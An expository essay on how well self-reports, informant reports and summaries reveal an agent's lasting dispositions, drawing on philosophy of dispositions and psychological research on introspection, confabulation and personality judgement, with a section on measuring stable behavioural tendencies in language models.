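# Self-reports and informant accounts as evidence of an agent's dispositions

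## What is a disposition, and how could a report reveal one?

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Honesty, a quick temper and a taste for risk are dispositions of people, and researchers now look for similar tendencies in large language models. Nobody can observe a disposition directly, because it concerns what an agent would do as well as what it does. An employer choosing between applicants, or a company deciding whether to release a model, therefore relies heavily on reports: what the agent says about itself, what others say about it, and summaries of what it has done.

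Suppose that Ruth often stays late at the office to help new colleagues. She says she does it because she likes them and wants them to do well. Colin, a colleague, says that she wants a promotion and that the head of department notices who stays late. They agree that Ruth stayed until eight on Tuesday and corrected a newcomer's spreadsheet, but they disagree about her motive, meaning the aim or desire that produced the act. Their answers also suggest different expectations about her. If Ruth is kind, she will probably still help next month, when the head of department is on leave, but if she is only ambitious, she will probably stop.

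A person's motive on one occasion can differ from their disposition. An ambitious person may help once out of pity, and a kind person may one evening mostly want her boss to notice her. So a true account of Ruth's motive on Tuesday may be a poor guide to her character, and vice versa.

In 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle tied the two more closely together. On his view, to say that a man boasted from vanity is to say that he did what a vain man would do in that situation, not that he felt a pang of vanity before he boasted. The definition of motive above is stricter, since it requires an aim that actually produced the act. But Ryle's advice on settling disputes about motives is useful on either view. He imagined a man who gives up a good salary for a modest government post, perhaps from patriotism and perhaps to escape military service. We can start by asking him, though he may well not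 be frank, even with himself. The better test is whether the rest of his conduct fits a patriot or a man afraid of the army.

### Tendencies that may never show

Ryle used the brittleness of glass as his model of a disposition. A brittle glass may never break, but it would break if something struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the general form, the simple conditional analysis: an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Character traits are more complicated than brittleness because they have no single typical display. Ryle noted that Jane Austen needed a great variety of scenes to show one heroine's particular kind of pride.

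A disposition can exist without leaving any trace, because the circumstances that would trigger it may never arise. A man who would take bribes may spend his whole career in a job where nobody offers him one. An honest report of his record would then not show whether he would take one.

Behaviour can mislead even when the circumstances do arise, and philosophers have used such cases against the simple analysis. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material will survive a blow, although it seems as fragile as before. The packing masks its disposition to break. *Teleological Dispositions* uses the example of a poison that is disposed to kill, but doesn't kill a person who also swallows the antidote. A deadline of her own could mask Ruth's kindness in the same way.

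A "fink" is a device that changes the disposition at the moment of testing, like a gadget that senses when someone is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live. A rough human equivalent is a careless worker who really does become careful for the length of an inspection. A "mimicker" produces the behavior expected of a disposition that isn't there. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it will break when struck if a man who hates the sound tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. On Colin's theory, Ruth's ambition mimics kindness by producing the same acts for as long as the boss is watching.

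Philosophers disagree about how to repair the conditional analysis. David Lewis proposed that the object must have an internal property that would help cause the behaviour if it lasted long enough. This deals with finks, but not with the packed glass, which keeps its molecular structure when struck and still does not break. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, reports that most philosophers now reject the conditional analysis because of such cases, and offers an amended version of Lewis's. Others, including Sungho Choi, defend the simple version by specifying the circumstances more strictly. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not when struck with it. The dispute matters little to someone reading a report on an employee or a machine, because on either view "she is helpful" is incomplete without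 the circumstances in which she helps and what might be preventing her from helping.

### Single acts and long averages

Psychologists also argued about whether broad dispositions exist. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed research on how well personality measures predict behaviour, and how well behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in another. Psychologists usually express such relations as a correlation, written r, which ranges from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relation, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. Mischel found that the correlations rarely exceeded .30 to .40, and he concluded that the idea of traits as broad dispositions was untenable. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of .30 accounts for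 9%.

Defenders of traits had a good reply. David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of well-known experiments on the power of situations into correlations, and found that they were about as large as the correlations between traits and behavior. The correlation for Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks, was about .40. If a correlation of that size is too small for traits to matter much, then situations do not matter much either.

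Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 by proposing to average behaviour over many occasions instead of looking at single acts. Any one act depends on mood, sleep, who else is in the room and chance, and averaging cancels out much of their effect. *How Similar Are Students’ Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* describes this as a methodological solution to a conceptual dispute. If behaviour on one occasion correlates at r with behaviour on another, the expected correlation between two averages of k occasions each is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), provided that the occasions are comparable. With r = .20, averages of five occasions correlate at about .56 and averages of twenty at about .83.

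Real data show the same pattern, less dramatically. Fleeson and Gallagher (2009), in *The Implications of Big-Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation*, pooled fifteen studies in which people repeatedly reported, during ordinary life, how they had just been behaving. A questionnaire score for extraversion correlated at only .18 with extraverted behaviour at a single moment, but at .42 with a person's average. Across the five broad traits, the correlations with average behaviour ran from .42 to .56. However, the participants described their own behaviour as well as their own traits. Someone who wrongly thinks of herself as talkative could make the same mistake on the questionnaire and in the hourly reports, which would inflate the correlation.

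Fleeson concludes in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that the situation side was right about momentary behaviour and the trait side was right about long-run trends. *How Stable, Really?* recounts that in Fleeson and Gallagher's data one person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people differed from each other, and that the typical person regularly showed most levels of most traits. Introverts have loud evenings too, but fewer than extraverts do.

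Some situations also reveal more than others. Almost everyone stops at a red light, so stopping doesn't show whether a driver is bold or timid. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* explains this by analogy with exam questions, which cannot separate strong students from weak ones if everybody gets them right or everybody gets them wrong. Almost nobody turns aggressive with very little provocation, and many people do with a great deal, so an observer learns most about who has a temper when provocation is moderate. A hundred observations of Ruth being polite to the head of department reveal less about her than a few made when she had a free choice.

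Mischel himself ultimately accepted that people have stable personalities. In 1995, he and Yuichi Shoda argued that much apparent inconsistency in a person's behaviour follows a stable pattern. For example, a person may be reliably warm with juniors and reliably curt with equals. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* counts their theory among the most influential in the field, along with whole trait theory, which treats a trait as the spread of a person's momentary behaviour over time. Mischel and Shoda's theory is close to the view philosophers had reached, that a person's character is a set of conditionals, each describing what the person does in particular circumstances.

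The report "Ruth stayed on Tuesday because she felt sorry for him" describes one act, and knowing her general character would only weakly support or undermine it. "Ruth is kind" describes a trend, so a single kind or selfish evening is hardly evidence for or against it.

### Kinds of report, and what they leave out

Ruth's answer is a self-report, an agent's own statement about its traits, motives, intentions or past conduct. Colin's is an informant report, which comes from a person or system that has observed the agent. A summary condenses a record of conduct, and its writer may never have met the agent. For example, a personnel officer may reduce ten years of appraisals to a paragraph, or a program may reduce a long session of work by an AI system to five lines.

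Nearly all such accounts are partial reports, covering only some of the agent's conduct or reasoning. Sometimes the reporter has no access to the rest. Colin never sees Ruth at home, and Ruth may be mistaken about why she acted, since people don't fully know their own motives. Sometimes the reporter knows more but leaves things out. A former manager who likes Ruth and wants his reference to help her omits the two newcomers she refused to help. Other accounts are partial because they are short. Shortening is especially likely to distort descriptions of dispositions because the conditions tend to be dropped first. "Helps newcomers when the head of department is in the building" becomes "helps newcomers", which is true but omits the important condition.

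These faults need different remedies. Asking for more detail can undo compression, but it helps much less with selection, because the same person chooses what to add. It doesn't help with missing access, which requires another source.

Reliability and validity are standard terms for describing the quality of any measurement, including a report. Reliability is how consistently repeated or parallel measurements give the same result. Validity is how well a measurement reflects what its user wants to measure. If Ruth calls herself kind every year for ten years, her self-report is very reliable, but it may be invalid because she flatters herself in the same way each time.

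Low reliability limits how strongly two measures can correlate. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which people's ratings of their own self-control correlated at only .10 with their performance on laboratory tasks of mental control. Some researchers blame the tasks, on which the same person can score quite differently from one session to the next, but this can explain only part of the weak correlation. If the questionnaire had a reliability of .80 and the task .40, the true correlation would still be only about .18. Either the self-ratings are inaccurate, or the questionnaire and the task measure different things under the same name.

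### How much a report should change one's mind

A report is evidence for a disposition to the extent that it would be less likely if the agent lacked the disposition. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this: it is the probability of the report if the agent has the disposition, divided by its probability if the agent does not. The rule for using it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

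where the prior odds are the odds before hearing the report and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Say that Ruth is as likely to be kind as merely ambitious (odds of 1 to 1), that 90% of kind helpers would say they help out of kindness, and that 60% of ambitious ones would say the same. The ratio is 90/60 = 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 1, and the probability that she is kind rises from 50% to 60%.

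The change is small, even though the statement sounds sincere, because ambitious people have every reason to say the same thing. If Ruth had said she was after a promotion, her report would have been stronger evidence. If 20% of ambitious helpers would admit this and only 2% of kind ones would say it of themselves, the ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of ambition, and the probability of ambition rises from 50% to about 91%. These percentages are invented, but an unflattering self-report is generally stronger evidence than a flattering one. How convincing a report sounds matters less than how likely people without the disposition are to give it.

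People do not reason this way unaided. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) argued from experiments that people predict whatever outcome most resembles the evidence, and give too little weight to how common that outcome is and how reliable the evidence is. Participants with statistical training made the same mistake. A vivid account of Ruth's ambition would probably persuade listeners who had never asked how many people in her office are ambitious, or how often Colin is right.

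### What the word can mean for a language model

The conditional idea of a disposition carries over to language models without any assumption that they have experiences. Owens (2014), defending a theory of what it is to have beliefs, desires and character traits, separates dispositions to act, to think and to feel. One can ask about a model's tendencies to act, which for a language model means what it writes and which tools it uses, and leave the question of feeling open. (On Owens's own theory feelings are part of having a trait, so a model without them would presumably have at most part of what "kind" means in a person.)

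In this thinner sense, a model's disposition is a stable pattern in its output across prompts and contexts. *Narrative Landscape* (2026), which compares the choices models make when they plan stories, looks for regularities specific to one model that recur when researchers repeat the same controlled task many times. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a measured profile describes the model only if it reappears with different questions, framings and tasks. As the title suggests, many published profiles do not meet this standard.

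*EigenBench* (2025), a method for scoring how well models' conduct fits a set of values, gave five models five different personas, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate", in the instructions before the task. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. The paper treats the 21% as a sign of dispositions that persist across prompts. That seems fair, and the 79% is weaker evidence against such dispositions than it looks, because a persona prompt explicitly tells the model to behave differently.

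*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested nine models in five deployment contexts. Averaged over eleven traits, the model accounted for 40% of the variation, the context for 40%, and the particular combination of the two for 20%. The combination effect means that the models' ranking on a trait can change between contexts, which would not happen if context shifted every model's score equally. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking in every context, agreement averaged .66, and it fell to .36 for fear.

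Some tendencies do seem to hold across different situations. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested models in three differently built situations and found that most kept their relative attitude to risk, so a model that was cautious in one was usually cautious in the others. Three situations are not many, and not every model was consistent, but this kind of result would justify calling a model risk-averse without adding "in this test".

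*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) points out that a language model keeps no information from one run to the next unless someone feeds it back in, and that small changes of wording can change its answers. Ruth can try to remember what she did last Tuesday, but a model asked about its conduct that day has only its training and the text in front of it, and the same model may have done the work under different instructions. A report on a model therefore needs to state its conditions even more than a report on Ruth does, including the model's version, its instructions and the kind of task it was doing.

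## How well do people know their own motives?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have argued about whether even honest people can know the causes of what they do by introspection, a way of learning about one's own states that outside observers lack. When Colin asks Ruth why she stayed late on Tuesday, she answers at once and does not seem to work it out from her past conduct, as he has to. Most people would say that she knows by introspection. If so, and if she is honest, she is the best witness to her own motive.

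### Explanations anyone could give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case against the idea that people know their own motives well. In one study, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no.

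Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause. A fine knit seems a more plausible reason for liking stockings than their position on a table. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have relied on a general belief about why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. An observer could give the same explanation without the check. Such reports are sometimes right, but on this view only because the general belief happens to fit the case.

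Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Participants read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how each fact had affected each rating. The researchers calculated the actual effects by comparing the ratings of people who had read different versions. Observers who had never seen the file answered the same questions from a one-line description of each fact.

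For intelligence, the participants' reports correlated at .94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses at .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers did about as badly. The two groups agreed closely with each other on all four ratings (.77 to .99), including the three on which both were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson drew from this the strict rule that an accurate self-report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess based on a general description of the situation.

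They found the same pattern in earlier research on helping. Bibb Latané and John Darley had shown that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Their participants persistently denied that the other people had influenced them, and outsiders who heard a description of the experiments also expected no influence. If Ruth is like these participants, Colin can learn little more from her explanation of Tuesday evening than from a stranger's guess about why people help new colleagues.

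Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. Some shoppers may have denied the influence of position because admitting it would have sounded foolish. The studies also do not rule out that people could report such influences accurately with training, or if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

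### Defending a choice one did not make

A shopper who cites the knit might still be partly right about her reasons. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a test in which some explanations could not be right. An experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. On some trials, he then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the face they had rejected.

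The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Counting every later claim to have noticed something raises the total to no more than 26%, so about three quarters of the swaps went unnoticed. Participants were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had played such a trick on them.

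Most of them explained the choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. For example, one man who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation a confabulation. Other reasons seemed to come from the real choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Many reasons would have suited either face. Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, scored them all for emotion, detail and certainty, and the explanations given after a swap scored the same as the rest. People questioned their own motives in only 5% of the explanations they gave after a swap.

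Confidence and detail did not help anyone distinguish explanations of real choices from explanations of false ones. If Colin believes Ruth because she sounds sure, he has a poor reason to believe her. The ordinary explanations may still have been true. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm, but they could not check the reasons people gave for choices they had really made. A person who praises dark hair may really like it and be wrong only about its part in this decision.

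Forgetting which of two strangers one pointed at is also very different from forgetting why one took a job. But *People confabulate with high confidence* recounts that researchers have since produced choice blindness with economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements. The paper links confident confabulation to decisions with weak internal support. If the link holds, people should confabulate more about choices where they barely preferred one option than about choices they felt strongly about. That would explain how people can show choice blindness in some cases and know themselves well in others.

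### Asking a better question

In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that the experiments required knowledge that the experimenters had hidden from participants. Each participant in the job-application study read only one version of the file. To know how the spilled coffee affected her rating, she would have had to know how she would have rated the same applicant without it, and only the researchers could estimate that. The statistics were also weak. Each correlation compared group averages for five facts, and a correlation of .14 from five points is compatible with almost any true value. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

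*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenter wanted to hear. It also objects to the comparison with observers, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. The close match on intelligence, where both groups were nearly perfect, therefore cannot show that the participants were guessing. This objection seems right, but it applies less well to the ratings on which both groups made the same mistakes. The simplest explanation for those is that both groups shared a theory of what influences people.

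In a sceptical 2014 review of unconscious influences on decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different objection to the stocking study, which was that the interviewers had asked about the wrong cause. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and switches to the latest one whenever it seems at least as good as the best so far. She will tend to end up with a pair on the right. She chose by judging quality, and that is the reason she reports. Position affected her choice only by fixing the order in which she looked, so she can honestly deny having chosen by position.

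How well this defends self-reports depends on what they are used for. If Colin wants to know Ruth's motive, he needs to know the aim that guided her, and an answer like the shoppers' would be adequate. If he wants to predict what she will do next, he also needs to know the influences she never considered. A shop assistant who believed the shoppers' reasons would still expect them to choose the same pair after the table was rearranged.

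Newell and Shanks also ask that a test of awareness be sensitive, with questions specific enough to bring out what a person knows. In a well-known gambling task from the 1990s, players started to favour the better decks of cards before they could explain, in answer to broad questions, what was good about them. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task in 2004 with more precise questions, players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better.

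Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 and 1984 that people can reliably report thoughts they are attending to, either by thinking aloud during a task or by recalling a particular episode straight afterwards. Reports become unreliable when the question calls for something the person never had in mind, such as a cause, a generalisation over many occasions or a guess about what they would have done. By this standard, Colin would do better to ask Ruth that evening, "What were you thinking when you sat down with him at six?" than to ask her, "Why do you help newcomers?" A truthful answer would still leave out anything that influenced Ruth without crossing her mind.

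### Comparing stated reasons with choices

Both sides of this argument relied on fairly crude measures of what had really influenced people. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used a better one. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films, with nine features of each option listed in a table. Then they said how much they had cared about each feature. In the standard model of such decisions, the value of an option is

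V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is the option's score on a feature and each w is the weight the person gives that feature. A person with a weight of .75 on size and .20 on the kitchen will usually prefer a large home with a bad kitchen to a small one with a good kitchen. With enough choices, a researcher can work backwards to the weights that best explain them. The model allowed for shortcuts too, such as deciding on a single feature. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the full weighing that earlier studies had assumed for everybody, so those studies had probably misjudged how well people knew themselves.

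The weights people reported matched the weights behind their choices well. The average correlation per person was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes, and .57 for films. The task was easier for around half the participants in the home studies, who used only one feature and just had to name it. Excluding people who used only one feature, the averages were still .75, .82 and .52. People were less accurate in describing how they chose. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy also varied widely between individuals, and no questionnaire about introspection predicted who would do well.

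Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights. These observers knew far more than the ones in the job-application study, but they still did worse than the people who had made the choices, with average correlations .17 lower for homes and .25 lower for films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict how accurate people would be about the weights in the home studies. The average prediction was .44, about half the true figure, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic.

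This is strong evidence that people know something about their choices that outsiders cannot easily infer. As Morris and colleagues acknowledge, this knowledge may not come from introspection in the strict sense, since a participant could draw on private memories of flats she has lived in. The conditions also made the task easier, because participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing and every possible influence was labelled on the screen. In the stockings study, position was not labelled as a possible influence. The two results are compatible if people know fairly well how they weighed the considerations in front of them but often miss influences that they would not think of as considerations.

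Even there, self-knowledge may not be as poor as the early studies suggested. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues tested awareness of eleven classic biases in 727 people. Participants' reports of how each bias had affected them correlated at .30 to .45 with its actual effect, well below the figures for homes.

The research closest to Ruth's case concerns motives for helping others. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) reported five experiments, with 2,191 participants, that compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices implied. Self-reports tracked choices closely, and they shifted when the researchers shifted people's preferences. They were also more accurate than observers' inferences, though observers have some advantages in judging broad traits.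 But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misstate how much they cared about others. If Ruth thinks she ought to help for her colleagues' sake but mostly wants a promotion, her account is likely to be wrong on the point Colin cares about, though she may not be lying.

### From intention to act

Ruth can also say what she is going to do. In the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, intention is the immediate source of deliberate action, and it comes from a person's attitude to the act, the expectations of people who matter to them, and their sense of whether they can do it. Hundreds of studies based on the theory have asked people about an intention and checked later whether they acted on it.

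Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner combined 185 of these studies in 2001 and found an average correlation of .47 between intention and later behaviour. This figure probably overstates somewhat how well intentions predict behaviour, because people who want to seem consistent can adjust their reports of what they did to fit the intentions they stated earlier. The theory as a whole explained 31% of the variation in behaviour when people reported it themselves, but only 21% when someone else observed or recorded it.

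Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review, which drew mostly on studies of health, found that typically 53% of people who intended to do something did it, compared with 7% of people who did not intend to. Most mismatches between intention and behaviour therefore come from people not doing what they intended, and someone who says she will not do something is more likely to be right than someone who says she will. Thomas Webb and Sheeran later analysed 47 experiments that changed people's intentions. The experiments strengthened intentions by about two thirds of a standard deviation but changed behaviour by only about one third. Intentions therefore help to cause action, but habit, forgetfulness and lack of opportunity interfere.

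A specific intention generally predicts an act better than a broad trait does. The reason, Ajzen and Martin Fishbein explained in 1977, is that a statement predicts behaviour best when the two match in action, target, context and time. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed this with attitudes instead of intentions. They asked women about birth control and checked two years later whether the women had used the pill. Attitudes to birth control in general correlated with use at only .08, compared with .53 for attitudes to using the pill and .57 for attitudes to using it during the next two years.

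A specific intention contains information that a trait leaves out. When Ruth says, "I'll stay until seven on Thursday and go through the accounts with him," she has probably thought about her train, her own deadline and whether she likes this newcomer. The self-description "I'm a helpful person" reflects none of this, but it better predicts how often she will help over a year.

However, the specific statement is weak evidence of how Ruth would act on other Thursdays or with other colleagues, and it is hardly evidence of her motive. She could sincerely intend to stay until seven, and do so, out of either kindness or ambition.

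### Interpreting oneself and making up one's mind

Philosophers disagree about what people are doing when they report their own attitudes, and their answers affect how far to trust the reports. Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that we interpret ourselves much as we interpret others, using the same mental faculty. On his account, we have direct access to our sensations, mental images and inner speech, but not to our judgements, decisions and intentions, which we infer quickly and without noticing. Ruth hears herself think "poor man, I'll give him an hour" and interprets this as pity, just as Colin would if she had said it aloud.

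The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "introspection" for processes that yield knowledge of one's own mind and not of anyone else's. Carruthers denies that Ruth introspects her motive in this sense. Confabulation fits his view well, since a faculty for interpreting people will produce a fluent but wrong answer when its evidence is misleading, and a person who has just received the wrong photograph has very misleading evidence. The advantage that Morris and colleagues found is not a serious problem for him, because people who make a choice have more to interpret than people who watch, including what caught their eye and what they said to themselves.

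If Carruthers is right, we should treat a self-report as a well-placed witness's interpretation. Ruth has observed herself more than anyone else has, so her account is usually worth having. Her sincerity and certainty add little support, because she isn't aware of the interpreting and it would feel the same if it went wrong. It makes sense to ask what she noticed or thought at the time, and then to consider whether that supports her conclusion.

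Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), thinks that this picture leaves out the person's role in deciding. If someone asks me whether I believe it will rain, I look at the sky and make up my mind about the weather, rather than looking into my mind. Likewise, Ruth answers a question about her intentions by considering what to do. Moran calls such a statement an avowal. By making it she commits herself, and the commitment is part of what makes the statement true. Someone who could discover her own intentions only from evidence, as a patient might accept from a therapist that she must resent her brother, would be estranged from them.

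A 1980 experiment by Steven Sherman shows how a self-report can help cause the behaviour it predicts. He asked one group of people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity, and 48% predicted they would. When the charity later asked them, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. The predictions therefore greatly overstated how many people would have agreed without predicting, but were much closer to how many agreed after predicting. Later reviews have found a much smaller average effect from asking such questions, and the experiment cannot show that commitment in Moran's sense was the cause.

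On Moran's account, an avowal is evidence in roughly the way that a promise is. Its value depends on whether Ruth stands by what she says and accepts that other people may hold her to it. If she tells the newcomers that she is there for their sake, they have grounds for complaint when she stops helping as soon as she is promoted. An avowal can be evidence in this way of what she intends now and the reasons she is prepared to act on, but not of why she stayed last Tuesday, because no decision she makes today can settle that. Carruthers's advice is more useful for explaining past acts, even for a reader who rejects the rest of his theory.

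Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. Because the decision is his, the gambler cannot treat his resolution as a mere forecast without giving it up. But he would also be foolish to ignore the fact that he has failed before. An outsider has no resolution to keep and can simply look at how many times the gambler has stopped before.

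## Who describes a person more accurately, the person or those who know them?

An outsider can count the gambler's failures only if he has seen them. Colin sees much of what Ruth does at work, little of what she does elsewhere, and none of her thoughts. Ruth has been present for all of it, but she also cares more about the answer. Psychologists have compared self-ratings with ratings by friends, relatives, colleagues and strangers, and neither kind is more accurate overall. The result depends on the trait, how the informant knows the person, and what the researchers treat as the truth.

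### Four steps to an accurate judgement

David Funder's realistic accuracy model, published in 1995, describes how one person can correctly judge another's personality. The process has four steps: relevance, availability, detection and utilisation. If any of them fails, the judgement goes wrong.

Relevance means that Ruth's kindness affects what she does. If the firm makes everybody spend an hour a week with newcomers, an unkind colleague would spend the hour too, so Colin learns nothing about Ruth's kindness by watching her do it. Availability means that the behaviour happens where Colin can see or hear it. Ruth may do her kindest things at home or in private messages.

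Detection requires Colin to notice what she does. He may have his headphones on and miss her giving up her lunch break to calm a newcomer who has lost a file. Utilisation requires him to draw the right conclusion from what he noticed. He may see every evening she gives up and still put it down to ambition, or he may mistake the duties of her role for her character.

Funder treated accuracy as the product of the four steps, so small losses compound. If each step preserved 80% of the information about Ruth's kindness, only about 41% would remain after all four (0.8⁴). Nobody can measure the steps this precisely, but the model helps to show which step is at fault. Moving Colin's desk next to Ruth's would improve availability and perhaps detection, but it would help little if he reads ambition into everything she does.

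Connelly and Ones (2010) point out in *An Other Perspective on Personality* that self-knowledge depends on the same steps. Ruth has access to far more of her own behaviour than Colin does, but she may not notice how curt she sounds when she is tired, or may interpret it generously. Researchers can partly separate the steps for outside observers by comparing several of them. They cannot do this for self-ratings, because only Ruth can provide hers.

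Funder also expected some people to be better judges than others. Connelly and Ones wrote in their review that researchers had struggled to find measurable qualities that predict who will judge well. An employer who trusted Colin as "a good judge of character" would have had little research to support her at that time. There is much better evidence about which traits are easy to judge and which informants are well placed to judge them.

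### Checking both against recordings

To find out whether people describe themselves more accurately than their acquaintances do, a researcher needs a measure of what they are like that comes from neither source. Laboratory studies provide one by observing behaviour, and they have tended to find acquaintances more accurate. In a 1996 study by Kolar, Funder and Colvin, acquaintances' ratings correlated at .44 on average with how people behaved in the laboratory, compared with .28 for self-ratings. But people may behave unusually when they know a psychologist is watching.

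Studies of daily life have tended to find people's descriptions of themselves more accurate than informants' descriptions, but most of these studies measured daily life through self-reports. For example, de Vries, Broks and colleagues found in *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality* (2022) that Dutch employees' ratings of their own personalities were strongly related to burnout. The employees also rated their own burnout, so a tendency to answer negatively could have inflated the correlation, as with the reports of momentary behaviour described earlier.

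Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, tried to avoid both problems. Eighty students rated how much they did everyday things, such as laughing, watching television and talking on the phone, compared with the average person. Each also named three people who knew them well, and 182 of these informants, mostly friends and parents, rated the students on the same list. The students then spent four days wearing a small audio recorder, which switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes without their being able to tell when. This produced about 300 usable recordings per student, and research assistants noted what the student was doing in each one.

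Averaged over twenty behaviours, self-ratings and the informants' combined ratings each correlated at .26 with the recordings, while a single friend's ratings correlated at .23. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, translates a correlation of .30 into being right 65 times out of 100 about whether someone is high or low on a trait, compared with 50 times for guessing. On the same conversion, .26 means being right 63 times.

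Most people expect a different result. Vazire and Mehl had asked 61 other people to predict the accuracy of self-ratings and ratings by close others. These people expected self-ratings to be clearly more accurate for every behaviour in the list except laughing.

Students and informants tied overall, but their accuracy differed on some behaviors. Students were better than their informants at judging how much they argued (.28 against −.05). Informants were better at judging how much students talked one-on-one (.25 against −.06) and attended class (.33 against .07). Informants also seemed better at judging time spent with other people, and students at judging time spent watching television, but chance could explain these two gaps. Both groups judged music and phone use well, and crying and time spent outdoors poorly.

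The differences on these particular behaviours are weak evidence. Only three of the twenty comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance. Arguing, the only behaviour that self-ratings clearly predicted better, appeared in 0.2% of recordings, less than one recording per student on average. The evidence is firmer that people and their informants each know something the other doesn't. Adding informants' ratings to self-ratings significantly improved the prediction of seven behaviours, and adding self-ratings to informants' ratings also significantly improved the prediction of seven. Together, the two sets of ratings correlated at .33 on average with what the students did.

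Several things probably kept all these correlations low. Four days is a short sample of a person's life. Many of the informants were parents or friends from home who rarely saw the student on campus, so they were judging behaviour in one setting from experience of another. The students had a small advantage over the informants, since they could steer their own behaviour to fit the answers they had just given. As Vazire and Mehl acknowledge, the recorder captured only simple behaviour that makes a sound. It could not capture the behaviour that matters most in Ruth's case, such as helping someone, showing respect or competing.

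### Hidden traits and flattering traits

Simine Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) proposes a general account, the self-other knowledge asymmetry model, which sorts traits along two dimensions. Observability is how much a trait shows in behaviour other people can see. Talkativeness is high in observability and anxiety is low, since people can hide their worries. Evaluativeness is how good or bad it is to have the trait. Most people, for example, would mind being thought stupid much more than being thought quiet.

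The model predicts that people will judge themselves more accurately than others judge them on traits that are hard to see, because they have information others lack. Others should be more accurate on highly evaluative traits, because people find it hard to be objective about themselves when the answer matters to them. Both should be about equally accurate on a visible and fairly neutral trait such as talkativeness.

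Vazire had 165 people rate themselves on a form with 40 traits. Four friends of each participant and up to four strangers who had met the participant in the laboratory filled in the same form. She compared the ratings with performance on tasks that included intelligence tests, a group discussion and a speech designed to make people nervous. According to WashU's announcement, *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), self-ratings were more accurate than those of friends or strangers for inner states such as anxiety. Friends were better judges of intelligence and creativity, which people had difficulty judging in themselves.

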